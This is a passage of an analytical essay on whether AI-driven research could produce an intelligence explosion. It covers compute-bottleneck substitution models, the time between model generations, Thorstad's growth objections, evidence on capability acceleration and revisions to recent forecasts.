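L is research labour and E is compute for experiments, both starting at 1. ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, adding labour alone cannot raise output above 2^(−1/ρ) times its starting pace. This ceiling is 2 times when ρ is −1, 4 times when it is −0.5, and 32 times when it is −0.2. As ρ approaches 0, the ceiling disappears and output becomes the square root of L × E, the formula Cotra assumed.

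Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress, has used models of this kind. Its researcher Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that compute probably wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion, at least in its early stages. More efficient algorithms make experiments cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them. Better researchers also choose more informative experiments and learn more from small ones. Most estimates of ρ come from ordinary companies, where labour has never become a thousand times more plentiful.

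The first of these replies works only if small experiments are good enough. If researchers need to test ideas on models as large as the newest ones, experiments grow with the models, and more efficient algorithms don't let researchers run more of them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated a model of each case using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Labour could replace compute fairly easily in their basic model, but not when they accounted for the growing size of the newest models. The same data therefore support opposite answers, depending on how large a useful experiment has to be.

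*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck strong enough to stop further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because coding each idea took a day or two, and that they now try far more.

If Cotra is right that algorithms are improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, a ρ of −1 is too low, because it allows at most a doubling. A ρ of −0.5 would fit if labour had sped up by a factor of 14 to 42. Staff reported a factor of about 12, which is close enough that a ρ of −0.5 can't be ruled out. Anthropic would then already be more than halfway to the fourfold maximum that this value allows. A doubling of overall progress is too small to show whether a bottleneck is close.

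### The time between generations

Toby Ord has raised a different problem, generation time, which is the interval between one AI model and the successor it helps to build. In the Jones model, greater efficiency speeds up research immediately, but in practice developers have to train and test a new model before it can help. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this delay and the rising difficulty of further improvements.

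Suppose each generation of AI makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. If every generation takes six months, research becomes 2.25 times as fast each year, which is very fast growth but never becomes an explosion. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes two thirds as long as the one before, infinitely many generations would fit into 18 months. That can't actually happen, but it shows that the pace of progress depends heavily on whether generations get shorter.

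Developers can shorten the time between model generations to some extent. A more efficient training method can produce an equally good model in less time, and a company can improve an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, an interval that would allow about five generations a year. Patel expects automated research to fit as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, about six years' worth, into one year. Each of the five generations would then have to add as much progress as more than 14 months did at the old pace. So unless generations become much shorter, automated researchers would have to make each step much larger than today's, as well as work faster.

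### Thorstad on growth

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that predictions of an intelligence explosion rely on growth assumptions that nobody has properly defended. Good ideas usually become harder to find. Even in computer chips, a famous success, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that even when hardware has improved exponentially, performance at tasks such as chess or weather forecasting has often improved only linearly.

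The feedback model already includes the rising difficulty of AI research, so that difficulty alone doesn't settle the matter. The estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 imply that research has become harder, but too slowly to outweigh the growth in the research force that comes with each improvement. A forecast based on these estimates must also assume that r stays above 1 through many more doublings. But r could fall below 1 once researchers have found the easier improvements, and the acceleration would then fade.

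The point about performance is harder to answer because the model describes efficiency, and doubling efficiency isn't the same as doubling intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues accept that efficiency could keep accelerating while ability does not. They also distinguish the narrow ability to improve AI from the broader abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. For example, AI might become extremely good at reducing training costs while remaining mediocre at running a company.

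### Is the acceleration missing?

If AI were speeding up AI research as much as these forecasters think, AI's measured abilities should be improving at an increasing pace. Ramez Naam, who also made the complexity argument about protein folding, argues that they are not. When he rescales the capability index, recent models look much less exceptional.

Scores for public models partly support him. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at these scores could see one jump, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and an otherwise steady rate of progress. Anthropic attributed that jump to human research. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that Mythos may have been unusually large, trained with perhaps 10^27 FLOP. If so, progress could slow again once compute returns to its trend. Anthropic may also have trained its models to do especially well on the benchmarks in its own index.

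Other evidence does show acceleration, but the feedback loop may not be the cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models could be a one-time discovery that people made without AI's help, which wouldn't imply further acceleration.

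Growth in total revenue can also mislead, because it can speed up when no single company's growth does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold all along. Combined growth sped up because Anthropic came to make up a larger share of the total.

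The best answer to Naam is that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models show a faster trend, and METR thought these models made a one-time jump less likely. His objection is weaker now than it was before November 2026. It would become strong again if the models released over the following year were no better than expected from the old trend.

### Errors in both directions

Some recent forecasts have been too fast and others too slow, sometimes from the same people within a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened in 2025. Measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to 75%, and AI's contribution to research was among the things behind schedule. At the time, Lifland's median date for AI to automate all coding was in the early 2030s. By November, the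 group had concluded that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which is a harder milestone than automating all coding.

Others had underestimated the speedup. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows this question closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

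Cotra's forecasts of AI time horizons may have been first too low and then too high. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (range 5 to 66). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) then guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by December. METR's November figure for public models was up to 27 hours. It was based on harder tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier figures, but her original forecast now looks closer than the revision. This is a reason to be careful with forecasts that moved by years after a single report, even one as significant as METR's.

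### What the short timelines still take from evolution

Neither the AI Futures Project's methods nor Patel's argument relies on an estimate of how much computation evolution did. Benchmark scores, staff surveys and the pace of research are enough to make their forecasts. Evolution's slowness isn't good evidence that superintelligence is far off either, because no animal ever worked on designing its successors.

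Evolution gave humans some abilities that AI still lacks, such as learning a new job from a few weeks of experience. The human brain is good evidence that machines could have these abilities, but it doesn't show whether AI researchers will need a month or twenty years to work out how. Forecasters who expect the answer in 2027 are relying on AI's skill at well-specified research to carry over to problems nobody has yet managed to specify.

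Evolution offers no example of intelligence above the human level. The forecast beyond that level depends on whether improvements keep coming faster than they get harder to find, and every estimate of r so far comes from research that people led.
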